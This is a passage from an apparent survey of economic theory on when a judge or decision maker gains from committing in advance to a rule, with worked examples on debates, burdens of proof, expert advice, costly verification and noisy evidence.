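A second speaker therefore helps only if he can respond to the first. One of the best rules for a debate in sequence is this:

| Debater 1 opens with | Debater 2 wins only by answering with |
|---|---|
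| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

Debater 1 wins wrongly when only facts 1 and 2 favour him, or only facts 3 and 4. He loses wrongly when exactly facts 1, 3 and 5 favour him. Lotteries would not reduce these three errors, because a rule that sometimes decides by lottery is an average of rules that never do, and its errors are the average of theirs.

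Under this rule, neither fact 1 nor fact 3 answers the other, although all five facts carry equal weight. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule contains some pair like this. They also found signs that people judge arguments in a similar way. They asked 58 students whether a report about Wednesday's television programmes or an equally good one about Thursday's would better answer a report about Tuesday's, and about 69% chose Wednesday. But a rule simple enough to state in ordinary words may work badly. If the facts concern Bangkok, Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, the judge could require debaters to answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region. That rule makes seven errors, more than the best rule for a single speaker.

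Glazer and Rubinstein then let the judge decide freely after the debate. They find that the judge would still follow the best rule if the debaters behaved as follows. Debater 1 opens with the lowest-numbered fact that debater 2 cannot successfully answer or, if there is none, the lowest-numbered fact in his own favour. Debater 2 replies with his lowest-numbered successful answer or, if he has none, the lowest-numbered fact in his own favour.

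Suppose debater 1 opens with fact 1 and debater 2 answers with fact 3. Debater 2 would have used fact 2 if he could, so facts 1 and 2 must favour debater 1. Debater 1 then has the majority unless facts 4 and 5 both favour debater 2, so the judge believes there is a 3/4 chance that debater 1 is right and rules for him, as the rule requires. If debater 2 answers with fact 2 instead, the judge can infer that debater 1 had no unanswerable opening. Debater 1 has the majority in only one of the five combinations of facts consistent with this, so the judge rules for debater 2, again as the rule requires.

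The value of commitment is zero, but without it the judge could end up in a worse equilibrium. In one that Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural, debater 1 names the first fact in his favour, and debater 2 names the next fact after it that favours debater 2. The judge infers that each debater skipped only facts that favoured his opponent, and makes seven errors. A committed judge could rule this equilibrium out, because a fixed rule turns the debate into a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side's chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium of such a game, so the judge would make exactly three errors.

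Letting the debaters make claims as well as arguments removes all the errors. Debater 1 lists three facts that he says are in his favour, and debater 2 wins only by showing that one of them is not. If a majority of the facts favour debater 1, he can list three that do and win. Otherwise, his list must contain a false claim, and debater 2 can expose it. The judge has no reason to depart from this rule, since it always gives the right answer.

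### When neither side produces proof

Opponents may know the truth but be unable to prove it. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who sets the compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator does not know how much evidence either side has, so unravelling fails. In Shin's equilibrium, each side reports only the evidence that helps its case.

The arbitrator's ex post response to silence then works like a burden of proof. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and both sides know which. The plaintiff has proof of the true value with probability 0.8, and the defendant, independently, with probability 0.4. If neither shows anything, either the claim is valid and the plaintiff lacks proof, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or the claim is worthless and the defendant lacks proof, which has probability 0.5 × 0.6 =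 0.3. A judge who minimises squared error therefore awards

100 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25

If the two sides were equally likely to have proof, the award would be 50. Even without a legal rule requiring it, silence counts more heavily against the plaintiff because the plaintiff is more likely to have proof of a valid claim.

A judge who can commit does better, however. Suppose it announces these awards:

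- 6 if the plaintiff admits that the claim is worthless.
- 82 if the defendant admits that it is valid.
- 100 or 0 if neither side admits anything and one side proves the claim's value.
- 10 if neither side admits or proves anything.

A plaintiff with a worthless claim who refuses to admit it gets 10 if the defendant lacks proof, which has probability 0.6, and nothing otherwise. That averages 6, the same as the award for admitting it. A defendant who contests a valid claim pays 100 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2, which averages 82. If both sides care only about the average award, the side in the wrong is therefore willing to admit it. The judge's expected squared error is

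0.5 × 6² + 0.5 × 18² = 180

compared with 0.1 × 75² + 0.3 × 25² = 750 without commitment. No equilibrium without commitment has a lower error than 750, because a plaintiff with a worthless claim can always behave like one with a valid claim and no proof, and a defendant can do the reverse.

The committed judge does better by replacing a gamble with its average, much as a settlement does. The judge has to commit because it would rather award 0 or 100 after an admission, and if advocates expected that, nobody would admit anything. The gain also depends on measuring the judge's mistakes by squared error. A court that could only accept or reject the claim would reject it if neither side produced proof, and would err with probability 0.1. No committed rule would do better, because averaging a gamble does not make a wrong verdict less likely.

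### When an extra opponent makes things worse

Evidence can also be costly to show, as when a firm must pay lawyers to sort and redact documents. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) ask how these costs change the effect of adding a second advocate. Their advocates receive separate signals about the same fact and, as under Dye evidence, may have nothing to show.

If showing and hiding evidence are both free, each advocate uses the same cut-off it would use if it were the only advocate, just as advocates with independent types do.

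If showing evidence is costly, an advocate near the cut-off may stay silent to save the cost, even though the judge then underestimates its case. The advocate expects the other advocate's evidence to move the judge's estimate closer to the truth on average, which makes silence less harmful. Each advocate therefore shows less when the other shows more, and the judge can end up worse off with two advocates than with one, even if the two want opposite things. Kartik and colleagues note that this qualifies Shin's 1998 argument for adversarial procedures, which relies on competition bringing out more information.

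Penalties for hiding evidence have the opposite effect, leading each advocate to show more when the other does. An advocate near the cut-off hides evidence only if the judge will overestimate its case by enough to make up for the penalty. The other advocate's evidence tends to correct that overestimate, which leaves less reason to hide.

Commitment can help the judge when showing evidence is costly. If adding a second advocate would make the judge worse off in every equilibrium, the judge could commit to ignoring that advocate and respond to the first as if there were no other. Without commitment, the judge would use any evidence the second advocate showed, and the first advocate would take that into account.

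### Experts who share a bias

Advocates who want the same thing from the judge can leave the judge with no information. Wolinsky (1999), in *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts*, studies a decision maker whose experts share preferences that differ greatly from its own. For example, a political leader may be keener than the medical experts to approve a vaccine for emergency use. Cabau and Li (2022), in *Verifiability and effective persuasion*, set out a version in which each expert independently has either a favourable or an unfavourable finding. An expert with a favourable finding can prove it or hide it, but one with an unfavourable finding can prove nothing.

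These payoffs from approval fit the model. There are four experts, each finding is favourable with probability one half, and everyone gets 0 if the judge does not approve.

| Favourable findings | Judge's payoff | Each expert's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | −40 |
| 1 | −2 | −40 |
| 2 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 or 4 | 3 | 2 |

The judge wants to approve if at least two findings are favourable, and the experts want approval only if at least three are. With no information, the judge would not approve.

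Suppose that every expert with a favourable finding showed it. The judge would then approve after seeing two or more. An expert's finding would change the decision only if exactly one other expert also had a favourable one. Two favourable findings are enough for the judge to want approval but not for the experts, so the expert would rather hide the finding.

The same reasoning rules out every other equilibrium in which the judge learns something useful. If the judge would approve with an expert's proof but not without it, the other evidence is too weak to justify approval to the judge. The experts are so much more cautious than the judge that they would oppose approval even with one more favourable finding. An expert whose proof would decide the matter therefore always hides it.

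The judge learns more if the experts can talk to each other. If all four can share their findings, they will show them to the judge whenever at least three are favourable, because they then want approval themselves. Wolinsky also finds, more surprisingly, that the judge can learn even more if the experts can talk only within smaller groups. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) explains that each group chooses a single report, knowing that it matters only if it changes the decision.

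Suppose the four experts form two pairs, and the judge approves if either pair shows two favourable findings. A pair with two favourable findings knows its report matters only if the other pair has at most one. In that case, the total number of favourable findings is three with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3. Approval therefore gives the experts (2/3) × 2 − (1/3) × 3 = 1/3 on average, so the pair shows its findings. As a result, the judge sometimes approves when only two findings are favourable, which the experts would have prevented if all four could talk.

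Commitment can be better still. Wolinsky finds that in some cases a committed judge can get its best outcome in all but one state. In the example, the judge can announce that it will approve if it sees at least two favourable findings, refuse if it sees one, and approve with probability 1/4 if it sees none. An expert with a favourable finding now has two things to consider:

- If exactly one other expert has a favourable finding, showing the proof leads to an approval that costs the expert 3. This has probability 3/8.
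- If nobody else has one, showing the proof prevents a 1/4 chance of an approval that would cost the expert 40. This has probability 1/8.

The expected gain from showing the proof is (1/8) × 10 − (3/8) × 3 = 1/8, so every expert with a favourable finding shows it. The judge makes the right decision unless all four findings are unfavourable, in which case it approves a quarter of the time. An uncommitted judge would never carry out this threat to approve, because it would know that no finding favoured approval.

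| Arrangement | When the judge approves | Judge's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No communication or commitment | Never | 0 |
| All four experts talk | At least three favourable | 0.94 |
| Experts talk in pairs | At least one pair has two favourable | 1.31 |
| Commitment without communication | At least two favourable, or a 1/4 chance if none are | 1.59 |
| Full information | At least two favourable | 2.06 |

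Commitment has value here even though the experts' findings are independent. The theorem for independent types also assumes that an advocate's payoff depends only on the decision and its own type, but here each expert cares about everyone's findings, so whether an expert wants approval depends on what the others know. The judge's payoff in the example is also not a weighted sum over the experts, as the theorem requires, but commitment can help even when it is. Suppose there are three experts, and approval with S favourable findings gives the judge S − 1.6 and each expert S − 2.8. The judge still learns nothing useful without commitment, but gets 0.175 on average by committing to approve only if all three show favourable findings.

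Cabau and Li show that the judge can learn everything without commitment if the experts can prove unfavourable findings instead of favourable ones. Cautious experts want to show unfavourable findings, and an expert with a favourable finding cannot prove an unfavourable one. But the judge cannot count on this equilibrium, because there are others in which some experts always hide their unfavourable findings and the judge has to rely on the rest. The experts prefer that outcome if the judge then takes a more cautious decision than it would with all the findings.

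When experts assess the same thing, a committed judge can use their agreement to encourage honesty. *Aggregation of Expert Opinions* describes a commander who consults field officers without knowing their preferences. With a small probability, the commander singles out one officer for scrutiny, and if that officer's report agrees with the majority, the commander may not make the preferred decision. This requires commitment because the commander must sometimes give up the preferred choice after learning what the officers know. The expected loss can be small because the commander rarely singles out an officer.

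Full commitment is not always best when many people hold pieces of the relevant information. In *Vague Politics*, Heese considers a principal who observes what a group does collectively, which determines the menu of policies the principal can choose from. The aim is a high guaranteed payoff across many ways information might be spread through the group. The best arrangements sometimes rule out one policy and leave the principal free to choose among the rest. In some scenarios, these arrangements do better than any rule that fixes the decision completely.

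## Which preferences and choices make commitment strictly valuable?

A judge who can only accept or reject gains nothing from commitment, but a judge with a third possible response can gain from it. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with one advocate and two types, where both types rank the three responses in the same order.

### Three responses instead of two

The example fits a foundation that can award an applicant a full grant, award a half grant, or refuse. Every applicant prefers a full grant to a half grant and a half grant to a refusal. Applicants with large projects deserve a full grant but have no evidence. Applicants with small projects deserve a half grant and have a document that proves it. The foundation gains 1 from awarding the right grant, loses 1 from awarding the wrong one, and gets 0 from refusing.

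| Applicant's type | Probability | Can present | Full grant | Half grant | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large project | 0.4 | No document | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Small project | 0.6 | The document, or no document | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the foundation commits to giving a half grant to anyone who shows the document and refusing everyone else. Applicants with small projects then show the document, since they prefer a half grant to a refusal. The foundation gets 1 from each of these applicants and 0 from the rest, so its expected payoff is 0.6. No other rule without lotteries does as well.

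An uncommitted foundation also gives a half grant to anyone who shows the document, but its response to silence depends on which applicants stay silent. Let q be the share of small-project applicants who hide the document. Giving silent applicants a full grant contributes 0.4 − 0.6q to the foundation's payoff, giving them a half grant contributes 0.6q − 0.4, and refusing them contributes 0.

- If q is below 2/3, the foundation gives silent applicants a full grant. Everyone with a small project would then hide the document, which would make q equal to 1, so this is not an equilibrium.
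- If q is above 2/3, the foundation gives silent applicants a half grant. Everyone therefore gets a half grant, and the foundation's payoff is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- If q is exactly 2/3, silent applicants contribute 0 whatever the foundation does. The third of small-project applicants who show the document contribute 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2.

The foundation gets 0.2 in every equilibrium, so commitment is worth at least 0.4. The committed rule refuses applicants with large projects in order to deter applicants with small projects from hiding the document. Once only applicants with large projects stay silent, the foundation would rather give them full grants, so in 40% of cases it has to carry out a refusal it regrets.

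When a judge can only accept or reject, a harsh response to silence becomes credible because unacceptable types join the silent group, having nothing to lose when they would be rejected anyway. Here, the only applicants who could lower the judge's assessment of the silent group are those with small projects, and they would lose a half grant by joining it.

The foundation can do better still with a lottery. Under the rule above, applicants with small projects strictly prefer to show the document, so the foundation can give silent applicants a full grant with some probability. If applicants value a full grant at 2, a half grant at 1 and a refusal at 0, this probability can rise to one half, at which point hiding the document is as attractive as showing it. The foundation's payoff is then 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8, the most any rule can achieve with these values.

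Commitment helps because refusing a large project hurts the foundation much less than half-funding it does. If such a refusal gave the foundation −3 instead of 0, an even chance of a full grant or a refusal would be worth −1, the same as a half grant. Sher's concavity condition would then hold, and the foundation would get 0.2 with or without commitment.

### Types that want different things

Commitment also has value in standard problems of adverse selection, where the informed party usually has no evidence and the other side tells types apart by offering options that appeal to different types. An insurer may offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one, so that only customers who expect few claims choose partial cover. Their choice reveals that they are low-risk, and both sides could then gain from extending the cover at a price that reflects the lower risk. But if customers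 expected this, high-risk customers would choose partial cover too. The insurer therefore has to commit to leaving low-risk customers with less cover than is ideal.

The supplement by Ben-Porath and colleagues contains a simple problem of this kind. An organisation decides whether to provide a good that costs 3, and it can also pay cash. The recipient is equally likely to value the good at 5 or at 1, and has no evidence to show which. The organisation's payoff is the recipient's benefit from the good, minus the cost of the good and any cash it pays. It therefore gains 2 by providing the good to a recipient who values it at 5, and loses 2 by providing it to one who values it at 1.

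The best committed rule lets the recipient choose between the good and a payment of 1. The type that values the good at 5 takes the good, and the other type is willing to take the payment. The organisation's expected payoff is ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½. Without commitment, it would not pay a recipient who had revealed a low value, so both types would claim to value the good highly. The organisation would then get 0 on average whether it provided the good or not.

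The organisation's payoff has the form that the theorem of Ben-Porath and colleagues requires, but the theorem does not apply. The recipient's preferences violate simple type dependence because only one of the two types strictly prefers the good to the cash.

In another example in the supplement, a company uses commitment to make a threat. The company must send an auditor to one of two branches. The auditor has friends at one branch, with each equally likely, and can either prove which one it is or say nothing. The company wants to send the auditor to the branch without friends.

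| Company's decision | Auditor's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Send the auditor to the friends' branch | 1 | 0 |
| Send the auditor to the other branch | 0 | 1 |
| Dismiss the auditor | −1 | −1 |

A committed company can announce that it will dismiss any auditor who proves nothing. The auditor then always reveals where the friends work, so the company gets 1 and never has to carry out the threat. Without commitment, the company would never dismiss anyone, because it prefers either posting to dismissal. An auditor who proves where the friends work is sent to the other branch, while one who stays silent may be sent to theirs, so the company learns nothing useful and gets ½.

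The types need not even disagree about which responses are better, as in Hancart's example with three responses. One type has no evidence and has probability 0.4. The other can prove its type or stay silent. Hancart allows a range of values, and these numbers fall within it:

| Response | Payoff to the type without evidence | Payoff to the type with evidence | Judge's payoff from the type without evidence | Judge's payoff from the type with evidence |
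|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.75 | 4 | −0.25 |
| High | 3 | 1 | 5 | −1 |

The judge would like to give the high response to the type without evidence and the low response to the other. If it has not committed, it gives the low response to anyone who shows evidence. The type with evidence would therefore show it only if silence also led to the low response for certain. Either way, the judge treats both types alike, and the best it can do is give everyone the middle response:

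0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−0.25) = 1.45

The low and the high response would each give the judge 1.4.

A committed judge can promise the middle response to anyone who shows evidence. It answers silence with a lottery that gives the high response with probability 3/4 and the low response with probability 1/4. The type with evidence gets 0.75 either way, so it is willing to show the evidence. The type without evidence gets 2.5 on average, which is more than the 2 it would get from the middle response. The judge's payoff is

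0.4 × (¾ × 5 + ¼ × 2) + 0.6 × (−0.25) = 1.55

and no rule gives it more. The judge would want to change both responses afterwards, by giving the low response to anyone who showed evidence and the high response to everyone else. The judge's payoff again has the form that the theorem for several advocates requires, so the gain comes from the advocate's preferences.

### Paying for unfavourable evidence

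Commitment can also help when every type has the same preferences, if the judge has a separate way to pay for evidence. The supplement's example can describe an authority that issues driving licences. Half of the drivers are unfit and have a medical report that proves it, but they can hide the report. The other half are fit and have no evidence. A licence is worth 1 to every driver. The authority gains 1 from a correct decision and loses 1 from a wrong one. It can also pay drivers, and each unit a driver receives costs the authority 0.5.

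The authority's best commitment is to pay 1 to any driver who hands over a report of unfitness and to give everyone else a licence. Unfit drivers are willing to hand over the report because the payment is worth as much to them as the licence. The authority always decides correctly and pays half of the drivers, so its payoff is 1 − ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. Without commitment, it would keep the money once it had the report, so unfit drivers would hide their reports and the authority's payoff would be 0.

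A dean who has only a post to offer can reward a candidate for disclosing bad evidence only by giving them the post, whereas a licensing authority can compensate an unfit driver without issuing a licence.

The theorem for several advocates does not cover this case. It requires that whenever an advocate likes two decisions equally, the difference in their value to the judge does not depend on the advocate's type. Here, the driver likes a payment and a licence equally, but the authority prefers to give the payment to unfit drivers and the licence to fit ones.

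### A test to apply at the best rule

The general theorem that Lipman presents also provides a test for particular cases. *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019; working paper, revised 2023) calls a game aligned if the judge does equally well whichever best reply the advocate makes to the judge's best rule. Commitment has no value in an aligned game.

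The foundation's problem fails the test. Under the best rule, silent applicants have an even chance of a full grant or a refusal, and applicants with small projects are indifferent between showing the document and hiding it. The foundation gets 0.8 if they show it. If they hide it, the foundation gets

0.4 × ½ − 0.6 × ½ = −0.1

The test is valid only when applied to the best of all rules, including those that use lotteries. Refusing every silent applicant is not the best rule, so passing the test would not show whether commitment is valuable. That rule would pass because showing the document is the only best reply for applicants with small projects.

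Hancart shows that commitment also has no value under a weaker condition: the advocate has finitely many strategies, and the judge's payoff is continuous at the best rule, meaning that a tiny change to that rule can change the payoff only slightly. Here, the judge's payoff from a rule is what the judge gets when the advocate replies in its own interest and breaks ties in the judge's favour.

V is discontinuous at the foundation's best rule. Raising a silent applicant's chance of a full grant from 50% to 51% would lead everyone with a small project to hide the document, and V would drop from 0.8 to about −0.1. In Hancart's two-type example, making silence very slightly more attractive would reduce the judge's payoff from 1.55 to about 1.4.

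Another of Hancart's examples passes the continuity test even though the judge is not indifferent. A firm decides how much to invest in either of two products, and an employee who may be able to prove his productivity always wants more investment in the first. He can also take a course that doubles his productivity, and the firm does not know whether he has taken it. He does not mind taking it if the firm invests in the first product, but would rather not if it invests in the second.

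If the employee's productivity is ½ and he takes the course, the firm does best by investing 1 in the first product, which gives it a payoff of ½. The same investment gives the firm 0 if he does not take the course. The firm therefore cares about a choice that makes no difference to the employee. But he remains indifferent after any small change in the investment, so he is still willing to take the course. The course's benefit to the firm also shrinks to zero as the investment does, so the firm's payoff does not drop suddenly at the point where he stops being willing.

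### Why continuity is enough

Let R be the best rule and M the judge's payoff under it. Hancart's proof requires that, for every rule close enough to R, the advocate has a best reply to that rule that would give the judge M if the rule were R. Continuity guarantees this when the advocate has finitely many strategies. If the requirement failed in that case, there would be rules arbitrarily close to R to which the advocate's best replies were all worse for the judge, and V would drop suddenly next to R.

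1. Let the judge choose only among rules close to R. Let the advocate choose only among its best replies to the judge's rule that would also give the judge M under R.
2. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists often use to prove that equilibria exist, guarantees that some permitted rule R′ and some permitted reply fit together. The reply is one of the advocate's best replies to R′, and R′ is the judge's best nearby rule against that reply.
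3. Against this reply, R gives the judge M. R′ does at least as well, because R was one of the rules the judge could have chosen. But R′ cannot give the judge more than M, which is the most that any rule can achieve when the advocate replies in its own interest. Both rules therefore give the judge exactly M.
4. No rule further away does better against this reply. If one did, the judge could mix a little of it into R and get more than M from a nearby rule, which step 3 rules out. R′ is therefore the judge's best response among all rules, and the judge gets M in a Nash equilibrium without commitment.

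The result concerns Nash equilibrium, which allows empty threats. The auditor's case passes the test because an auditor facing dismissal has only one best reply, proving where the friends work. The company can threaten dismissal in a Nash equilibrium because it never has to act on the threat. But a perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires the company to respond sensibly even to unexpected silence, and dismissal is never sensible, so commitment is still worth ½ by that standard. Ben-Porath and colleagues extend their result to perfect Bayesian equilibrium only under more specific assumptions about preferences.

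Failing the test also doesn't prove that commitment has value. Suppose an employer assigns a worker to one of two jobs, and only the worker knows which one he would do better. He likes both jobs equally but would hate to be dismissed. If the employer asks him, he loses nothing by answering honestly, and the employer has every reason to act on his answer. The employer therefore gets its ideal outcome without commitment. Yet if it dismissed even a tiny share of the workers who named the first job, every worker would name the second. A tiny change to the best rule can therefore cause a sudden drop in the employer's payoff, even though commitment adds nothing.

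### When messages prove nothing

If advocates have only cheap talk but different types want different responses, the judge can learn something without commitment and can often learn more with it.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) considers a company that sets the capacity of a regional plant. The regional manager knows the local conditions, which determine a number θ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After allowing for expected demand, the company wants capacity to equal θ and minimises squared error. The manager wants capacity to equal θ + b, where b is her bias.

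Suppose b is 0.1. The manager cannot credibly report θ exactly, because if the company believed her, she would overstate it by 0.1. In the most informative equilibrium, she says only whether θ is below or above 0.3. The company then chooses 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoint of the range she reports. A manager who sees exactly 0.3 wants the company to choose 0.4, halfway between the two, so she is indifferent between the messages. The company's expected squared error is 0.0308.

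A committed company can let the manager choose any capacity up to 0.9. She chooses θ + 0.1 if θ is below 0.8, and 0.9 otherwise. The expected squared error falls to 0.0087. But a choice below the cap reveals θ exactly, and the company would then like to subtract 0.1, so it has to commit to leaving her choice alone.

For any bias up to ½, the best rule without lotteries is a cap of 1 − b, and the expected squared error is b² − (4/3)b³. This table compares it with the most informative equilibrium without commitment:

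| Manager's bias | Number of different messages | Error without commitment | Error with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0417 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

Commitment helps whenever the bias is strictly between 0 and ½. With no bias, the manager reports honestly even without commitment. With a bias of ½ or more, the company can do no better by committing than to disregard her report and set capacity at ½, which it would do without commitment too. The gain is greatest at a bias of ¼, where cheap talk first becomes useless but a cap on capacity still halves the error.

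In Jain and Roy's full model, the manager's bias depends on future demand, and the company can commission a public study of demand before she speaks. In their main example, the company's expected loss is 0.0243 if it commits only to the study and 0.0067 if it also commits to a decision rule. Without a committed rule, the company uses a deliberately imprecise study to keep the manager's advice informative. If it commits to a rule, it does better with no study, because the cap already limits the effect of her bias.

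Commitment can help even when the two sides agree on the ideal decision. In *Communicating about Endogenous Issues* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2026), a chief executive sets budgets for two products. A manager knows both ideal budgets, which vary independently around known averages, but the executive has time to understand only one figure. The executive and the manager differ only in which mistakes matter most to them. The executive cares 49 times as much about squared errors in the first product's budget as in the second's. The manager cares more about the total than about how the executive divides it.

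Without commitment, the executive gets 50 in every equilibrium, on a scale where 0 is her payoff from ignoring the manager and 100 is her payoff from knowing both ideal budgets. The manager reports either the sum of the two ideal budgets or the difference between them. The manager cannot credibly report the first product's ideal budget alone, because she would inflate it whenever the second product needed more money.

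The executive can do better by committing to use the manager's figure as the first product's budget and to keep the second product's budget at its average. The manager still inflates the figure when the second product needs more money, but only by a third of the extra amount. The executive then gets 87.1.

After receiving the figure, the executive would want to adjust both budgets, ideally moving the first product's budget above or below its average by 90% of the amount the manager reported, and the second's by 30% of that amount. This would raise the executive's payoff only from 87.1 to 88.4 if the manager did not expect it. An executive who could not commit to forgoing this gain would instead lose 37.1, because the manager would expect the adjustment and change her report.

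Lipnowski and Ravid prove that the executive strictly gains from commitment for almost all combinations of the two sides' priorities. If the manager could commit instead, she would gain only the ability to choose which equilibrium they play. The executive's gain also depends on having time for only one figure, since commitment would add nothing if there were time for two and the manager could report both ideal budgets truthfully.

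## Does commitment help when evidence is noisy or costly to gather or check?

Most results on the value of commitment assume that evidence is always accurate and that producing or examining it takes no money or effort. Without these assumptions, commitment can be valuable even to a judge who can only accept or reject.

### Paying for checks

Suppose an office decides whether to give grants to applicants who have no evidence. Half of them deserve a grant, and the office can pay 0.2 to find out whether a particular applicant does. The office gains 1 from a grant to a deserving applicant, loses 1 from a grant to an undeserving one, and gets 0 if it refuses.

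A committed office can promise to check everyone who claims to be deserving. Undeserving applicants then gain nothing by lying, so they are willing to tell the truth, and the office's payoff is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. But once every claim is true, the office would rather skip the checks to save money. If applicants expected this, they would all claim to be deserving.

An uncommitted office therefore checks claims only if at least a fifth of them are false, because skipping a check saves it 0.2 but loses it 1 if the claim is false. In the best equilibrium, the office checks every claim, and a quarter of undeserving applicants lie even though the office always catches them. The office then checks 62.5% of applicants instead of 50%, and its payoff is 0.5 − 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.375.

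Commitment is worth more if the office can fine liars. Suppose the fine hurts an applicant as much as a grant would help. A committed office then needs to check only half of the claims to deter lying, and its payoff rises to 0.45. An uncommitted office still gets 0.375, because it has no reason to check anyone unless a fifth of the claims are false.

According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, Townsend began the study of such rules in 1979, for contracts that involve payments. In a typical case, a lender cannot see how a borrower's business is doing. The borrower either repays a fixed sum or reports being unable to, in which case the lender pays to inspect the books. If this keeps borrowers honest, only those who cannot repay will say so, and so the lender would rather not pay for the inspection.

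In 2014, Ben-Porath and colleagues studied a judge who has one good to give away and cannot use payments. Suppose a dean has one post and two candidates, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. Neither has evidence, but the dean can learn a candidate's exact value at a cost of 8. The best rule favours one candidate and uses a cut-off v\*, which solves

E(v) = E max{v, v\*} − c

where v is the candidate's value and c is the cost of a check. The left-hand side is what the dean expects from hiring the candidate unchecked. The right-hand side is what she expects if she pays for a check and can then choose between the candidate and someone worth v\*. With these numbers the equation becomes 50 = 50 + v\*²/200 − 8, so v\* is 40.

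If the other candidate reports a value below 40, the dean hires the favoured candidate without checking anyone. Otherwise, she checks whoever reports the higher value and hires that person if the report is true. Her expected payoff is 60.8, compared with 50 if she never checks anyone and 58.7 if she always checks the higher report.

Neither candidate gains by lying under this rule, so if they report 70 and 55, the dean already knows that the first is worth 70. She would then save 8 by hiring that person without checking, which is why she needs to commit to the rule.

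### Why the rule looks like the one for Dye evidence

The dean also favours one candidate when candidates have Dye evidence, and the two cut-offs are closely related. If a candidate has proof with probability q, whatever the candidate's value, the equation for the Dye cut-off can be rearranged as

E(v) = E max{v, v\*} − ((1 − q)/q)(E(v) − v\*)

The last term takes the place of the cost of a check. Candidates without proof are worth E(v) on average, but the dean values them at v\*. There are (1 − q)/q of them for every candidate with proof. The term therefore measures how much the dean has to underrate candidates without proof, per candidate with proof, to get evidence from those who have it. If q is 5/9, the term is 8 and the cut-off is 40, the same as with paid checks.

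Ben-Porath and colleagues use this connection to find the best rules for costly checks, but they caution that not all of their results for evidence carry over. With Dye evidence, the judge has already seen the proof when it decides, whereas with costly checks it must still run a check to get the proof and has no reason to do so because the advocates are honest.

The same parallel appears in collective decisions, such as whether a government should build a hospital. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2020), Erlanson and Kleiner find that each resident should either vote for or against the hospital or make a specific claim about its value to them. The government gives more weight to specific claims and checks a claim only if that claim would decide the outcome. If residents can present evidence instead, those who prove a large benefit also get more weight than those who only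 state a side. But a government that pays for checks needs commitment, because it would expect every claim it checked to be true and so would otherwise have no reason to pay for the check.

### Evidence that can be wrong

In the standard models, a type that lacks a piece of evidence can never present it. Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, points out that this amounts to assuming evidence is perfectly accurate, and shows that commitment can be valuable when evidence is imperfect.

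For example, suppose an employee is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to an employer and knows which. The employee makes a claim and then takes a test that gives the right answer with probability 0.8. The employer sets a salary to minimise squared error, and the employee cares only about the average salary.

An uncommitted employer pays 80 after a good result and 20 after a bad one. It learns nothing from the claim, which is cheap talk, because if the employer believed it, a more favourable claim would raise the salary after either result. The expected squared error is 1,600.

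A committed employer can offer 23.5 to anyone who admits to being worth 0. Anyone who claims to be worth 100 gets 94.1 after a good result and 5.9 after a bad one. An employee worth 0 who made this claim would expect

0.2 × 94.1 + 0.8 × 5.9 = 23.5

and is therefore willing to admit the truth. The expected squared error falls to 1,176.

The gain comes from the uncertainty that noise creates. An employee worth 0 has some chance of passing the test, and the employer gains by replacing this gamble with its average, just as a committed judge does when a plaintiff and a defendant may both lack proof. Once employees are honest, the employer would rather pay them exactly what they are worth. It would especially regret having to pay 5.9, because of a misleading test result, to someone it knows is worth 100.

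| Accuracy of the test | Error without commitment | Error with commitment | Value of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 80% | 1,600 | 1,176 | 424 |
| 90% | 900 | 549 | 351 |
| 99% | 99 | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Commitment has no value if the test is perfect or no better than chance. If the test is nearly perfect, commitment cuts the error by about half, but the error is already small.

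Advocates may also be able to choose how noisy their evidence is. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, an employee names one person as a reference. The employee may not know exactly what the reference will say, but no reference will overstate the employee's value on average. Suppose an employee is equally likely to be worth 30 or 90. An employee worth 30 can name either a reliable reference who will say 30, or an erratic one who will say 90 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise.

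A committed employer can set every salary correctly by paying the reference's figure if it is 30 or 90, and nothing otherwise. An employee worth 30 then expects 30 from either reference, so they have no reason to choose the erratic one. But an uncommitted employer never pays less than 30, because it knows that every employee is worth at least that much. An employee worth 30 can therefore gain from the erratic reference and cannot lose. In the equilibrium that Ben-Porath and colleagues describe, employees worth 30 choose the erratic reference, and the employer pays 75 when the figure is 90. The expected squared error is 450, and no equilibrium reduces it to zero.

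### Why noise matters less when the judge accepts or rejects

The gain disappears in the same example if the employer can only hire or reject at a fixed wage. Suppose the wage is 60. An uncommitted employer hires anyone whose reference says 90. This gains 30 on every employee worth 90 and loses 30 on a third of those worth 30, so its expected payoff is

0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × ⅓ × 30 = 10

A committed employer cannot do better. An employee worth 30 can always imitate one worth 90 with probability 1/3, so the employer has to hire employees worth 30 at least a third as often as those worth 90.

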